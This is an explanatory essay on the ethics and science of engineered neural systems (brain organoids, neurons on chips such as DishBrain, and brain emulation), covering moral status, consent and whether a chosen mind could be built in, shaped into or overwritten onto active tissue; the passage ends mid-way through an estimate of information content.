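# Moral status and consent in engineered neural systems that develop or are copied

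## What engineered neural systems are and what imposing a mind would mean

An engineered neural system is a network of neurons that people have built from living cells or as a computer model. For more than a decade, laboratories have grown small pieces of human neural tissue from stem cells, mostly to study brain disorders that mouse models reproduce poorly. More recently, companies have connected cultured neurons to software and rented out the resulting systems, and researchers in a small branch of neuroscience are trying to reproduce whole nervous systems as computer models. Scientists disagree about whether such systems could come to have experiences and about how to find out.

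Growing neural tissue fires without any outside input, which biologists call spontaneous activity. This creates an ethical difficulty for anyone who might one day want to put a particular mind into such tissue, because the tissue may already have its own organisation and perhaps, though nobody knows, a point of view. Computer copies of brains present a similar problem, because their builders may have to run parts of a copy before finishing it.

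### Tissue, chips and emulations

A neural organoid is a three-dimensional piece of neural tissue, grown from stem cells, that resembles part of a developing brain. Researchers usually make the stem cells by reprogramming a donor's skin, hair or blood cells, and these can then turn into many other cell types. *Neural organoids in research*, a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, says the cells assemble themselves into brain-like structures while researchers supply nutrients and growth factors. The result is a pea-sized ball whose cells and molecules resemble those of a fetal brain up to roughly six months after conception. It has no blood vessels, so it stops growing at about 4 millimetres across, and the cells at its centre starve and leave a dead core. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age—but still have room to grow* (2026) lists this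 dead core as a limit of organoids, along with immaturity and inconsistent results. An organoid 4 millimetres across has a volume of about 34 cubic millimetres, compared with more than a million for an adult human brain.

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, says in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* that organoids "aren't brains". He bases this partly on their size but more on their architecture. Each organoid models one or a few brain regions, and nobody can grow one that represents the entire brain.

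Researchers can join organoids of different kinds so that they form connections with one another, producing an assembloid. One assembloid links tissue modelled on the cerebral cortex, the spinal cord and skeletal muscle, and when researchers stimulated the cortical end, the muscle twitched. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford joined four organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. This network can relay a signal that would hurt a person, but the bioethicist Alta Charo points out in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that it lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

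Researchers can also put organoids into animals, where they grow larger than they do in a dish. In September 2026 Pașca's group described mice with a genetic modification that leaves them only 2 per cent of their cerebral cortex. Within days of a mouse's birth, the researchers injected about four human organoids into the empty space, and the tissue took in about nine cases out of ten. Within months it had filled most of the gap, but Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* reports that it did not form the layers of a human cortex. After six months it was about as mature as the brain tissue of a six-month-old fetus.

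Other laboratories grow neurons directly on a chip fitted with electrodes. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, describe the closed loop these systems depend on. The electrodes pick up the neurons' firing, software treats that firing as an action in a simulated or physical environment, and stimulation carries the outcome back to the neurons, ideally in real time. The paper is confident about the future of these systems, but Brett Kagan has a commercial interest in them because he works for Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells them. The company's CL1 sells for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). By August 2026 there were 20 CL1s in Singapore and 120 in Melbourne, according to The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers,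 Singapore's newest data centre needs to be fed*. Each holds at least 200,000 human neurons, which technicians feed every three days.

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model, with no living cells, that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons distinguishes this from simulation, which matches a brain's behaviour without rebuilding the internal architecture that produces it. Emulation therefore requires a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. When Schons wrote, in October 2025, scientists had complete connectomes for nine individual worms and two fruit flies, and no model built on such data behaved convincingly like the animal.

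A fruit fly has around 140,000 neurons, fewer than a single CL1, yet it walks, courts, fights and learns. The arrangement of neurons evidently matters a great deal, and anyone who wanted to put a chosen mind into a neural system would have to control that arrangement.

### Tissue that would carry a person's mind

Nobody has made living tissue that carries a particular person's neural organisation, meaning the connections in that person's brain and their current settings, such as how strongly each connection passes a signal on. To carry someone's mind, tissue would need a state copy, which is a copy of those connections and settings. Organoids are routinely made from patients' cells and share the patients' DNA, but DNA does not record what a person has learned or remembers. Identical twins, for example, start from the same genome but have different memories. It is still easy to confuse such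 an organoid with a state copy. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics mentions a study in which some patients felt closer to neural organoids than to other kinds, because they thought neural organoids held more of their "individual essence".

Making one would require a way to read the organisation out of the donor, and no existing method comes close. Recordings that distinguish individual neurons in living people usually cover a few hundred cells. Schons estimates that the Neuralink implant, with its 1,024 electrodes, picks up between 300 and 1,200. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even the upper estimate is only about one neuron in 70 million. Brain scanners such as fMRI cover the whole organ, but each point in the image averages tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more. Schons and his co-authors also found no publication in which anyone had recorded every neuron in any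 animal's brain at the level of single cells.

Tracing connections is a separate problem. Scientists scan preserved tissue at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres, often after cutting it into ultra-thin slices, and then correct the computer's tracing by hand. A scan of one human brain would fill about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes). The largest piece of rodent brain imaged this way measures about one cubic millimetre. Even a finished map would leave out much of what a state copy needs, since existing connectomes lack the molecular labels that would help show how each connection behaves.

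Imposing a chosen organisation on tissue is even further off. An organoid's makers choose which molecules to add and when, then wait, and they do not always get the region they wanted. Annie Kathuria, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, once tried to make one type of nerve cell cluster and got brainstem organoids instead, Undark reports. Pașca told Live Science that living animals supply cues that matter for a neuron's development, and that researchers do not know what to add to a dish to replace them. Training can change how a culture responds to stimulation, but imposing a mind would require setting billions of connections to chosen values, which researchers cannot do when they cannot yet get a cortex to form its layers.

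### Moral status, sentience and consent

A being has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake. A valuable painting has no moral status. Someone who slashes it may seriously wrong its owner and everyone who loved it, but does not wrong the painting. A dog does have moral status, because we should avoid kicking it mainly for the dog's own sake.

There is dispute over what gives a being moral status. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports general agreement that a being has moral status if it has interests, such as an interest in pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. This makes it natural to look for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience differs from responsiveness, which a thermostat has, and from intelligence, which an unfeeling system might have. The meaning of "consciousness" is less settled. The Council uses the word for a sense of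 self together with a rich range of mental states, while many philosophers apply it to any experience, however dim. Writers on organoids sometimes use "sentient" and "conscious" interchangeably. Some scientists called an early culture of neurons on a chip "sentient" because of its behaviour, but others objected that nothing supported the term.

Moral status may also come in degrees. Kagan and colleagues appeal to a "subsidiarity principle", under which researchers should experiment on whatever has the lowest moral status among the suitable options. They conclude that laboratories should use neurons on chips instead of animals where they can. The argument is reasonable for a thin layer of cells, but it depends on the culture having lower moral status than the animal, which becomes less certain as cultures become larger and more brain-like.

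Consent is permission that someone gives freely, with an understanding of what it covers and the ability to refuse. It changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts open a patient's abdomen normally commits assault unless the patient has consented. The practical debate about consent for neural organoids has so far concerned the people who donate cells. Most biobanks, which store donated samples, do not mention brain organoids when they ask for consent, and researchers cannot describe to a donor uses that nobody has yet thought of. Nobody can ask the tissue itself for consent, whatever the donor agrees to.

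### Harming and wronging

Harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, while wronging someone means violating a claim they have, such as a claim to be left alone or to get what they were promised. The two often go together, as in a mugging, but either can occur without the other.

Wronging someone is different from harming them. Suppose a stranger lets himself into your flat while you are on holiday, sleeps on the sofa for a night and leaves everything as he found it. You never find out and lose nothing, but he has still wronged you, because you had the right to decide who came in. Now suppose a better baker opens across the road from your bakery and your business fails. She has harmed you, perhaps badly, but she has not wronged you, because you had no claim on your customers. Consent can also keep a harm from being a wrong. A boxer with a broken nose is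 worse off, but by entering the ring he gave up his complaint against the opponent who broke it.

Only a being with moral status can have claims of its own. If a laboratory destroys an organoid that feels nothing, it does not wrong the organoid, but it may well wrong the donor if it had promised to keep the tissue.

Harm also requires a comparison between how someone fares after an act and how they would have fared without it. This is usually easy, but it becomes hard when the act also brought the person into existence, because without it they would have had no life at all. Philosophers call the puzzle of how such an act could wrong anyone the non-identity problem, and it arises for a mind that somebody designs in advance.

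### The grown-brain example

The following case is invented, and parts of it may never become possible.

A laboratory has recorded a donor's neural organisation, down to every connection and setting. It grows a piece of tissue the size of a human brain to receive that organisation. The tissue becomes active in month 3. In month 12, the laboratory will impose the donor's organisation on it, so that whoever wakes up will have the donor's memories, habits and character.

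The recording, the brain-sized tissue and the means of imposing anything on it are fictional, but real tissue does become active before anyone has trained it. The months in the example are arbitrary. The example leaves open whether the tissue feels anything between month 3 and month 12, what the donor agreed to, and whether the resulting being would be the donor or someone new who remembers the donor's life. The tissue's target organisation is the set of connections and settings that the laboratory wants it to have. The laboratory might try to produce this organisation in three ways, which differ in what is already there when the work begins.

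Building in means laying down the target organisation before the system is active. The laboratory finishes the work before month 3 instead of doing it at month 12, so that the tissue's first activity already runs along the donor's connections. There is no earlier activity to lose and no earlier occupant to displace or consult. If a person does wake up with a character and a past that somebody else selected, do they have a complaint against whoever made that choice, when the alternative was never to have existed?

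Shaping means steering an already active system towards the target organisation by stimulation or training. Here the laboratory starts in month 3 and works gradually until it finishes in month 12, so one organisation does not replace the other on any single day. Parents and teachers also steer developing brains towards ends they have picked, but they do not set out to turn a child into a replica of a particular adult. Is shaping a kind of upbringing, or something that nobody may do to a child? And if the tissue feels nothing in month 4 but something in month 11, does it acquire a claim against the steering between those months?

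Overwriting means replacing the organisation that an active system has already developed. The laboratory leaves the tissue alone for nine months and then, in month 12, replaces whatever has formed with the donor's connections and settings. By then the tissue has a history, even if little has happened to it. Did it contain anyone who could be wronged? If so, did the laboratory change that individual, or did it end one life and start another in the same cells?

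## How neural tissue becomes active while it is being grown

In the grown-brain example, the tissue is active for nine months before the laboratory tries to put anything into it. Real young neurons also start to fire before they have anything to respond to, and their firing then changes in a fairly regular order as the tissue matures. Biologists have followed these changes in flat cultures of neurons, organoids, young animals and premature babies.

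### From single spikes to varied rhythms

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the axon, the fibre that carries the cell's output. A newly formed neuron has too few of these channels to spike properly. As it makes more, it begins to spike without a signal from any other cell, because small random changes sometimes push the voltage past the threshold.

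At first the neurons fire more or less independently. In *Characterization of Early Cortical Neural Network Development in Multiwell Microelectrode Array Plates*, Cotterill, Hall and colleagues (2016) used electrodes to record cultured cortical neurons during their first 12 days. The early spikes were sporadic and disorganised, but between days 5 and 12 they became much more frequent and better coordinated. The change was regular enough that the researchers could tell younger cultures from older ones by their firing alone.

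Organoids take longer to become active, and their neurons may not fire until after several weeks or months in culture, according to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*. Their firing rate then rises. In a cortical organoid described in *Magnetically reshapable 3D multi-electrode arrays of liquid metals for electrophysiological analysis*, the average rose from about 0.33 spikes per second at two months to 8.9 at six months, although individual readings varied widely.

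Meanwhile the neurons form synapses, the junctions where a spike in one cell releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. In the cortex, the main excitatory chemical is glutamate and the main inhibitory one is GABA. Once there are enough excitatory synapses, a few chance spikes can set off neighbouring cells, which set off their own neighbours, until much of the network fires within a fraction of a second in what is called a burst. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (2025), van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues showed that bursts depend on the synapses by giving organoids drugs that block glutamate receptors, which stopped the bursts completely.

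A burst in these organoids lasts a few hundred milliseconds, and several seconds of relative quiet can follow. The network may go quiet partly because firing together leaves it temporarily harder to excite. Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026) found this effect in preterm infants by measuring how the cortex responded to touch after a spontaneous burst (*Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability*).

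Later the bursts become less uniform, largely because inhibitory neurons have joined the network. When Van der Molen and colleagues blocked GABA receptors in five cortical organoids, bursts became more frequent and the neurons fired in a more rigid order, so inhibition had evidently been loosening the pattern. Biologists have long thought that GABA excites very young neurons instead of inhibiting them, but this result fits newer evidence that inhibition starts earlier. The team also followed seven human and mouse organoids as they aged, and in five of them the share of neurons that took part in every burst fell.

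### Comparing organoids with the fetal brain

The human fetal brain also becomes active before birth, and in a similar order. In slices of fetal cortex, researchers detected no spikes at 23 weeks of pregnancy, but by 26 weeks neurons in the deeper layers were firing and passing signals across synapses. In infants born very early, cortical activity comes in large bursts separated by quiet, much as it does in tissue grown in a dish.

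Some of the fetal brain's spontaneous activity comes from outside the cortex, and retinal waves are the best-understood case. Before the eyes can see, neighbouring cells in the retina fire together in waves that sweep across it, and the optic nerve carries this activity into the brain. Firing together helps neighbouring cells connect their axons to neighbouring places in the brain, which preserves the layout of the image. In mice the waves continue until about the time the eyes open, roughly two weeks after birth. When researchers disrupt the waves in animals, the brain's map of the retina is less precise. Spontaneous activity therefore helps wire the brain, but a cortical organoid with no retina attached lacks this source of it.

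*Opportunities and challenges in studying non-coding RNAs using neural organoid models* collects several published comparisons of organoid age with fetal age, and their results conflict. One study matched cortical organoids of about three months to a fetal cortex 11 weeks after conception, while another found that organoids of two and a half months overlapped strongly with the fetal brain at 19 to 24 weeks. Studies differ in how they grow and compare the tissue, so we cannot infer much about a piece of tissue's maturity from its age in months.

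*Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids* (Trujillo, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of electrical activity in organoids and preterm infants. The researchers recorded from cortical organoids every week for ten months. Firing rate, bursting and synchrony all rose steadily, and further than in flat cultures made from the same kind of stem cells. The organoids also developed nested rhythms, in which the timing of a slow wave governs the strength of a faster one. The researchers then trained a statistical model to estimate the age of preterm infants from features of their EEG, which records the brain's activity through electrodes on the scalp, and applied the model to the organoid recordings. On some of those features, the organoids' bursts resembled the infants'.

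The press overstated this result. Discover's *Brainwaves in Organoids?* listed headlines from that week, including "Mini-brains grown in a lab show neural activity like preterm babies". The rhythms are probably not an artefact, since Sharf and colleagues (2022), in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, later found that groups of organoid neurons fire together strongly enough to produce electrical fields in time with their spikes. But the comparison with preterm babies is problematic. An EEG records the combined activity of large areas of cortex through the skull, in a brain that is receiving signals from a body, whereas the organoid's electrodes sit against a tiny piece of tissue that receives none. To compare the two, researchers have to reduce both to summary features such as how often bursts occur, and very different systems can share those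 features.

Reviewers have since described the activity more cautiously. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, an August 2026 review, advises treating organoid rhythms as immature and simplified network properties rather than as equivalents of developed circuits. That seems right, because the 2019 recordings are good evidence that organoid activity matures over months without instruction, but weak evidence that an organoid resembles an infant's brain in any broader way.

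### Firing in a fixed order

Almost any network of living neurons will produce bursts, which are a crude kind of organisation. Van der Molen and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that neurons inside an organoid's bursts can also fire in a consistent order, and the preprint gives the details.

The researchers placed human organoids, some whole and some sliced, on chips with 26,400 recording sites, of which 1,024 could record at once. Software then separated the signals into units, each of which should correspond to one neuron. In eight organoids they found 1,048 units. Of these, 275, or about a quarter, fired at least twice in every burst, and the researchers called them the backbone. Backbone neurons reached their peak firing in much the same order from one burst to the next, and this held over recordings several hours long. Their timing was most precise near the start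 of the sequence and looser near the end. The remaining neurons fired in only some bursts.

A sequence like this could arise by chance if, for example, some neurons fire a lot. To test this, the team shuffled the spikes while keeping each neuron's average rate and the network's overall rate the same. The order disappeared, so the rates alone could not explain the sequence.

Flat cultures of mouse neurons served as a comparison. Researchers make them by breaking a piece of mouse cortex into separate cells, which destroys the original arrangement, and letting the cells reconnect on a surface. These cultures also burst, and some of their neurons fired in every burst, but those neurons all peaked at about the same moment rather than in sequence. Nine organoids grown from mouse stem cells did produce sequences, so the difference between species does not fully explain the result. Van der Molen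 and colleagues attribute it to growth in three dimensions. They may be right, but the cells in the flat cultures also had a different origin, and the experiment did not separate these causes.

The team also found sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but these were less consistent, and the researchers had to relax their definition of the backbone to firing in 70 per cent of bursts. The organoids are better evidence that the order does not require experience, because they had never received any sensory input, whereas a newborn mouse has already felt its mother and littermates.

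UC Santa Cruz, where much of the work took place, announced it in *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), which describes the instructions as being for understanding the world. That is a hypothesis about what the sequences are for. The researchers suggest that early sequences could give the brain a frame that the senses later adjust, but they recorded tissue that had no contact with the outside world and did not test whether it could understand anything.

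### Organoids that lived for years

Most organoid recordings come from tissue less than a year old, and organoid quality usually declines after three or four months. In August 2026, Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard reported in *Nature* that cortical organoids had survived for more than five years. Harvard says this is three times the previous record. Scientific American reports that the team kept some of them for two more years after submitting the paper, then ended the experiment.

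The cells aged at about the pace of cells in a human brain. Chemical tags accumulate predictably on a developing brain's DNA, and statistical models can use them to estimate a tissue sample's age. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) reports that these estimates matched the organoids' real ages. The older organoids also showed patterns of gene activity that normally appear after birth. Alysson Muotri, who led the 2019 EEG comparison and co-founded a company that uses organoids, said in The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* that gene activity does not always reflect which proteins a cell makes, and that the study still needed to measure the proteins.

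The oldest organoids began to lose neuronal signals at about one year, and the loss continued as they aged. "Everything was great, but the neurons were suffering," Arlotta said. Her team grew a new set and moved them at 70 days into a fluid with less glucose and a more natural balance of salts. After a year, these organoids had more neurons, more mature synapses and stronger network activity than organoids in the ordinary fluid, and they were still firing in bursts after two years. The organoids that survived for five years were a different set.

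Arlotta's team then mixed progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons, from nine-month-old and 15-day-old organoids. The older progenitors started producing neurons again, but they skipped the early steps. Within two weeks they had made cell types that normally appear at about two months. The younger cells had evidently not reset them, and Arlotta concludes that the cells keep a record of their own developmental time.

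### Why active tissue is not blank

These results suggest that neural tissue already has structure before anyone trains it. An untrained organoid has many weak connections and far fewer strong ones, as Sharf and colleagues inferred from the timing of spikes. Some of its neurons fire in every burst and in a preferred order. Its cells also have a developmental age that affects what they do next.

The sequences appeared in organoids from different cell lines, grown by different methods in separate laboratories, and also in mouse organoids, so they look like a general feature of how this kind of tissue grows. They do not amount to a memory or a personality, and they are no evidence that a donor's character has come along with the donor's cells.

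Growth may have produced the organoid's organisation directly, through the types of neuron that form and the places where they connect. Or the organoid's own firing may have strengthened some connections over the months, which would make the organisation partly a product of the tissue's history. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by studying an organoid that has been firing all along, so they have to suppress activity during growth to find out. Either way, the organisation is present before any training begins.

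Studies of young mice suggest that brains use existing sequences of neural activity when they learn something new. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, sequences resembling those of later navigation appear before the animal has had the relevant experience. Training may therefore work partly by recruiting existing patterns, and it could be harder to impose an organisation that doesn't build on them.

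The mixing experiment raises another problem for the grown-brain example. Suppose that in month 12 the laboratory set every connection to the donor's value. The cells would still be chemically 12 months old, while the donor's were decades old when the laboratory recorded them, and neurons of different ages may behave differently even when wired the same way. Nobody has tested this, but copying the connections might not be enough to make the tissue work as the donor's brain did.

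### What organoids still lack

The recordings come from very small, incomplete pieces of tissue. *Bioengineered human brain organoids and organ-on-chip platforms for exposure-aware assessment*, a review from September 2026, warns against treating organoids as miniature replicas of the brain. They reproduce selected features of fetal and early postnatal development much better than they do the organisation of a mature whole brain.

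Cortical organoids have only local circuits. In a person, the cortex also exchanges signals constantly with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays most sensory information, and long bundles of axons connect distant regions. Assembloids such as the four-part pain pathway add some long-range connections, but each reproduces only one chosen route among many.

An organoid in a dish has no body either. When a fetus kicks, its cortex receives signals about the movement. The assembloid that made a muscle twitch can produce movement, but it has no limb that sends back signals about its position. Closed-loop chips supply input, but only through a limited number of electrodes and in a code that the engineers chose, so it is a poor match for the input from eyes, skin and joints.

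The lack of a blood supply, which starves an organoid's centre, is harder to solve. Researchers can cut organoids into thin slices, like the half-millimetre ones in some of the sequence recordings, which keeps more of the cells alive but leaves a smaller volume of tissue. They are also trying to grow blood vessels inside organoids, and transplanting organoids into animals lets the animal's blood supply the tissue. None of these methods has yet produced anything near the size of a human brain.

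Recent work has made the most progress on organoids' age and electrical activity. In-Hyun Park, a geneticist at Yale who was not part of Arlotta's team, told The Transmitter that organoids usually model only the brain around and before birth and lack robust electrical activity. The new organoids partly overcome both limits. But even the longest-lived were only about the size of a peppercorn, with a little over a million cells each. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take tens of thousands of them, and they would still not be wired together.

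## How a chosen organisation can be put into a neural system

Researchers can influence how neurons connect and how a network responds, but only coarsely. They can choose the cell types, direct bundles of axons from one place to another, and change a culture's responses by stimulating it repeatedly. Engineers routinely set each connection in a computer model to a chosen value, but no method can do this in living tissue.

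### Building in

*Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories start by turning stem cells into particular kinds of neural tissue, adding molecules in a set order. Blocking certain signals turns the cells into neural stem cells, and other molecules then affect which region they come to resemble. Retinoic acid, for example, helps fix their position along the head-to-tail axis, depending on the dose and timing. A quicker method makes the cells overproduce a protein such as NGN2, which turns them into neurons, often skipping the intermediate stages. This gives nearly pure batches of one cell type, but a brain's activity depends on several types acting together. Both methods determine what sort of neurons form, but the neurons still form their own connections.

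Researchers control where the axons go by shaping the space in which they grow. They can print molecules onto a surface so that cells attach only along chosen paths, or confine the cells with silicone walls. One group grew neurons into a pathway with two inputs and one output. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) describes this pathway as a living logic gate. Used as an OR gate, it gave an output when either input was on.

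The same approach works with whole organoids. *Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* describes a device with small chambers linked by narrow channels. Axons grow from each organoid through the channels and form a bundle between neighbouring organoids. Researchers have connected two, three or four organoids this way, including in a loop.

Layout affects how a network behaves. Tohoku University's *Why Are the Brain's Nerve Cells Organized into Modules?* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers guided cortical neurons into interconnected clusters. Networks with well-formed clusters gave large responses to light aimed at one spot, while less modular networks responded differently.

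A more ambitious system, BioConNet, appeared in February 2026. King's College London's *Bioengineered neuronal 'circuit board' mimics conditions of the human brain* (2026) calls it fully programmable and claims that it can produce any possible circuit. That may be true of the layout, but choosing a route for a group of axons does not set the strength of each synapse at the end of that route, and a state copy would need those strengths too.

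When researchers connect organoids that are already active, each keeps its internal organisation and gains a link to its neighbours, so the combined system's organisation is only partly built in.

Software is very different. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers train a network of simulated spiking neurons on an ordinary computer and then transfer its connection strengths to a specialised chip. Every connection strength is set before the chip processes its first input. If the builders of an emulation had a target organisation, they could load it in the same way.

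### Shaping, and the culture that played Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt at shaping, DishBrain, which connected cultured neurons to a simulated version of the video game Pong. The researchers grew human or rodent cortical neurons on a chip covered in electrodes, with about a million cells in each culture. They assigned one area of the chip to input and other areas to output. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position through which electrode was active and how fast it pulsed. Firing in the output areas moved the paddle.

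A culture has no obvious reward such as food, so the researchers used feedback that differed in predictability. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received the same regular stimulation each time. When it missed, the culture received stimulation at random places and times.

This design comes from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living systems act and adapt to make their inputs less surprising. The surprise of an input is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the system's internal model gives it. An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. Random stimulation is hard to predict, so its average surprise is high. If the theory is right, a culture should change so that it misses less often.

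The main measure was rally length, the number of hits before a miss. Kagan, Kitchen and their colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) note in *Playing Brains* that the human cultures did worse than the others at first but later overtook them, and averaged longer rallies than the mouse cultures.

Longer rallies do not establish the theory behind the experiment, because random stimulation might break up whatever firing pattern came before a miss while the patterns that came before a hit survive. Play would then improve even if the neurons had no internal model of the game. The training would count as shaping under either explanation, because the feedback steered an active culture towards behaviour that the researchers had chosen. The researchers did not choose the connections that produced this behaviour,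 and two cultures could reach the same score with different wiring.

The paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience". The researchers had defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They required a system to learn how the outside world affects it and how it affects the world, and to work out from its inputs when to act. Balci and other scientists challenged the wording in 2023, and Kagan's group replied the same year. In an earlier comment, the group had distinguished this sense of sentience from consciousness, citing blindsight, in which people respond to objects that they say they cannot see.

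Blindsight does show that a person can respond to something without experiencing it, but this is a good reason to choose a word other than "sentient". Most readers take "sentient" to mean able to feel, and a longer rally is no evidence of that. Milford and colleagues accept the researchers' definition for the sake of argument and think DishBrain itself may well not be conscious. They worry more about refined versions of it.

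### After DishBrain

Few groups have reproduced this kind of closed loop. In their 2025 review, Kagan and colleagues write that demonstrations of learning in closed-loop systems remain limited, and suggest this may be because the cells, electronics and software are hard to combine.

In a later example, UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports that its researchers trained organoids on a standard engineering problem by sending and receiving electrical signals. In this problem, a controller moves a cart from side to side to keep a hinged pole upright. The success rate was 46 per cent with electrical coaching and 4.5 per cent without it, according to The Daily Perspective's *Lab-Grown Brain Cells Just Passed a Classic AI Test* (2026).

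These results are plausible partly because researchers can also see the connections change. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues found that stimulation can alter synaptic strength in human organoids (*Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, 2025).

A University of Tokyo team led by Yoshiho Ikeuchi then asked whether a network's layout affects what stimulation can do to it (Starr, 2026, *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*). The researchers placed one, two or three organoids on each chip and left them for more than two weeks, while those sharing a chip connected with one another. Every day for the next two weeks, they stimulated each network 100 times at each of two locations and recorded the activity elsewhere on the chip. They used machine-learning software to guess from the recordings which location they had stimulated.

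The team chose pairs of locations that the software could not at first tell apart, so it guessed correctly only about half the time. With one or two organoids, the signals remained hard to separate. In networks of three, they became easier to distinguish, and the responses became faster and more stable. Networks of three that received no stimulation did not show this change.

Those comparisons are important because choosing pairs that looked inseparable on the first day could have created a false improvement. Some pairs would look more separable later simply because the first measurement was unlucky. But this should have happened in the smaller networks and the unstimulated ones too, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

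It is less clear whether the number of organoids made the difference. In the networks of three, the two signals entered through separate organoids and the researchers recorded from the third, while in the pairs both signals entered through the same organoid. The larger networks therefore had separate inputs as well as more tissue, and either could have helped.

The Tokyo experiment shows that repeated input can cause lasting changes in a network, even without feedback about success. It is weaker evidence that people can impose a particular organisation, because the researchers wanted the two responses to become different but did not choose what either should look like. The tissue's existing connections presumably also influenced the outcome.

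### Why the Braille result is not learning

In October 2026 a University of Bristol team published an experiment in which human organoids appeared to identify Braille letters. Ferreira (2026), in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, reports an accuracy of about 61 per cent with one organoid and 83 per cent with three. Random guessing among 26 letters would give just under 4 per cent.

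A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, which produced 1,300 recordings. Software divided each recording into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. It then converted the touch in each region into a train of electrical pulses, using features such as the touch's strength and duration to set the number, size, length and timing of the pulses. The researchers counted the spikes at every electrode in the half second after each stimulus. They gave the eight counts to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories.

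The program did the learning by adjusting itself until it could match patterns of spikes to letters, while the organoids received no information about whether an answer was right. The researchers did not test whether the tissue's responses changed with training, which they would have needed to find to show that it learned. Liu and colleagues call the work an encoding and decoding study rather than a direct test of learning. Tianyi Liu told Ferreira that the team had not set out to prove that organoids could read Braille as people do.

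An echo is a reasonable comparison. Someone might learn to tell from the echo which word a friend had shouted into a cave, without the cave having learned any words.

The team also gave the same type of classifier the electrical stimulation patterns directly, without any organoid. It reached 82 per cent, almost the same as with three organoids, so the stimulation already contained the information needed to tell the letters apart. The organoids preserved that information well, which is useful for anyone who wants to connect them to sensors, but they did not extract anything that the program could not have found without them.

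The team argues that the organoids made the system more resistant to noise. When the researchers corrupted half the electrode channels with one kind of random noise, accuracy remained at 83 per cent with three organoids but fell to 55 per cent without them. But they added this noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never received a noisy signal. The advantage may come from having three sets of responses, which give the classifier a backup when some of the numbers are wrong.

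In the Bristol recordings, stronger touch in one region did not always produce a stronger response at the matching electrode, and the activity did not simply move towards whichever electrode the researchers stimulated. The organoid's own connections changed the signal as it passed through. Those connections may differ between organoids, so the same stimulation might not shape two organoids in the same way.

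### Overwriting

Overwriting would have to remove the earlier organisation, much of which shaping can leave in place. *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids* reports that two organoids joined by axons responded to outside stimulation and showed short-term plasticity, a temporary change in how they respond. Their activity adapted to the rhythm of the stimulation and stayed at a raised frequency after it stopped. This does not show overwriting, because tissue can take up a new rhythm without losing its older patterns.

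Showing that one organisation had replaced another would require a stricter test. Researchers could train a culture on one task, train it on a conflicting task until it lost the first skill, and then teach it the first task again. If it relearned that task faster than an untrained culture learned it, part of the earlier organisation must have survived. People often relearn a forgotten language faster than they first learned it for much the same reason.

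Researchers cannot currently overwrite connections directly because the available tools affect too many neurons or synapses at once. An electrode affects many neurons near its tip. Light can activate chosen neurons if researchers have made them light-sensitive, but each neuron has many synapses, and activating it can affect all of them. Changing one connection also changes the firing of the cells around it, which may then alter other connections. In the grown-brain example, the laboratory would have to change billions of connections in month 12 while the tissue kept changing them too.

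Builders can easily overwrite an organisation in software by replacing one set of numbers with another, and the old organisation survives only if someone saved a copy. For an emulation, building in an organisation and overwriting one are therefore the same technical operation. They differ only in whether the model has already run, which may matter a great deal morally, depending on what the model was like while it ran.

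### How much information a connectome would need

These experiments are far from imposing a mind, as a rough calculation of the information they delivered shows. Choosing between two equally likely options takes 1 bit, so each Tokyo stimulus conveyed at most 1 bit about its location. Choosing between 26 takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so each Braille letter conveyed at most that much. The Bristol stimulation patterns were richer, with 32 numbers each, four for each electrode. Allowing 10 bits per number gives a generous upper estimate of 320 bits per pattern.

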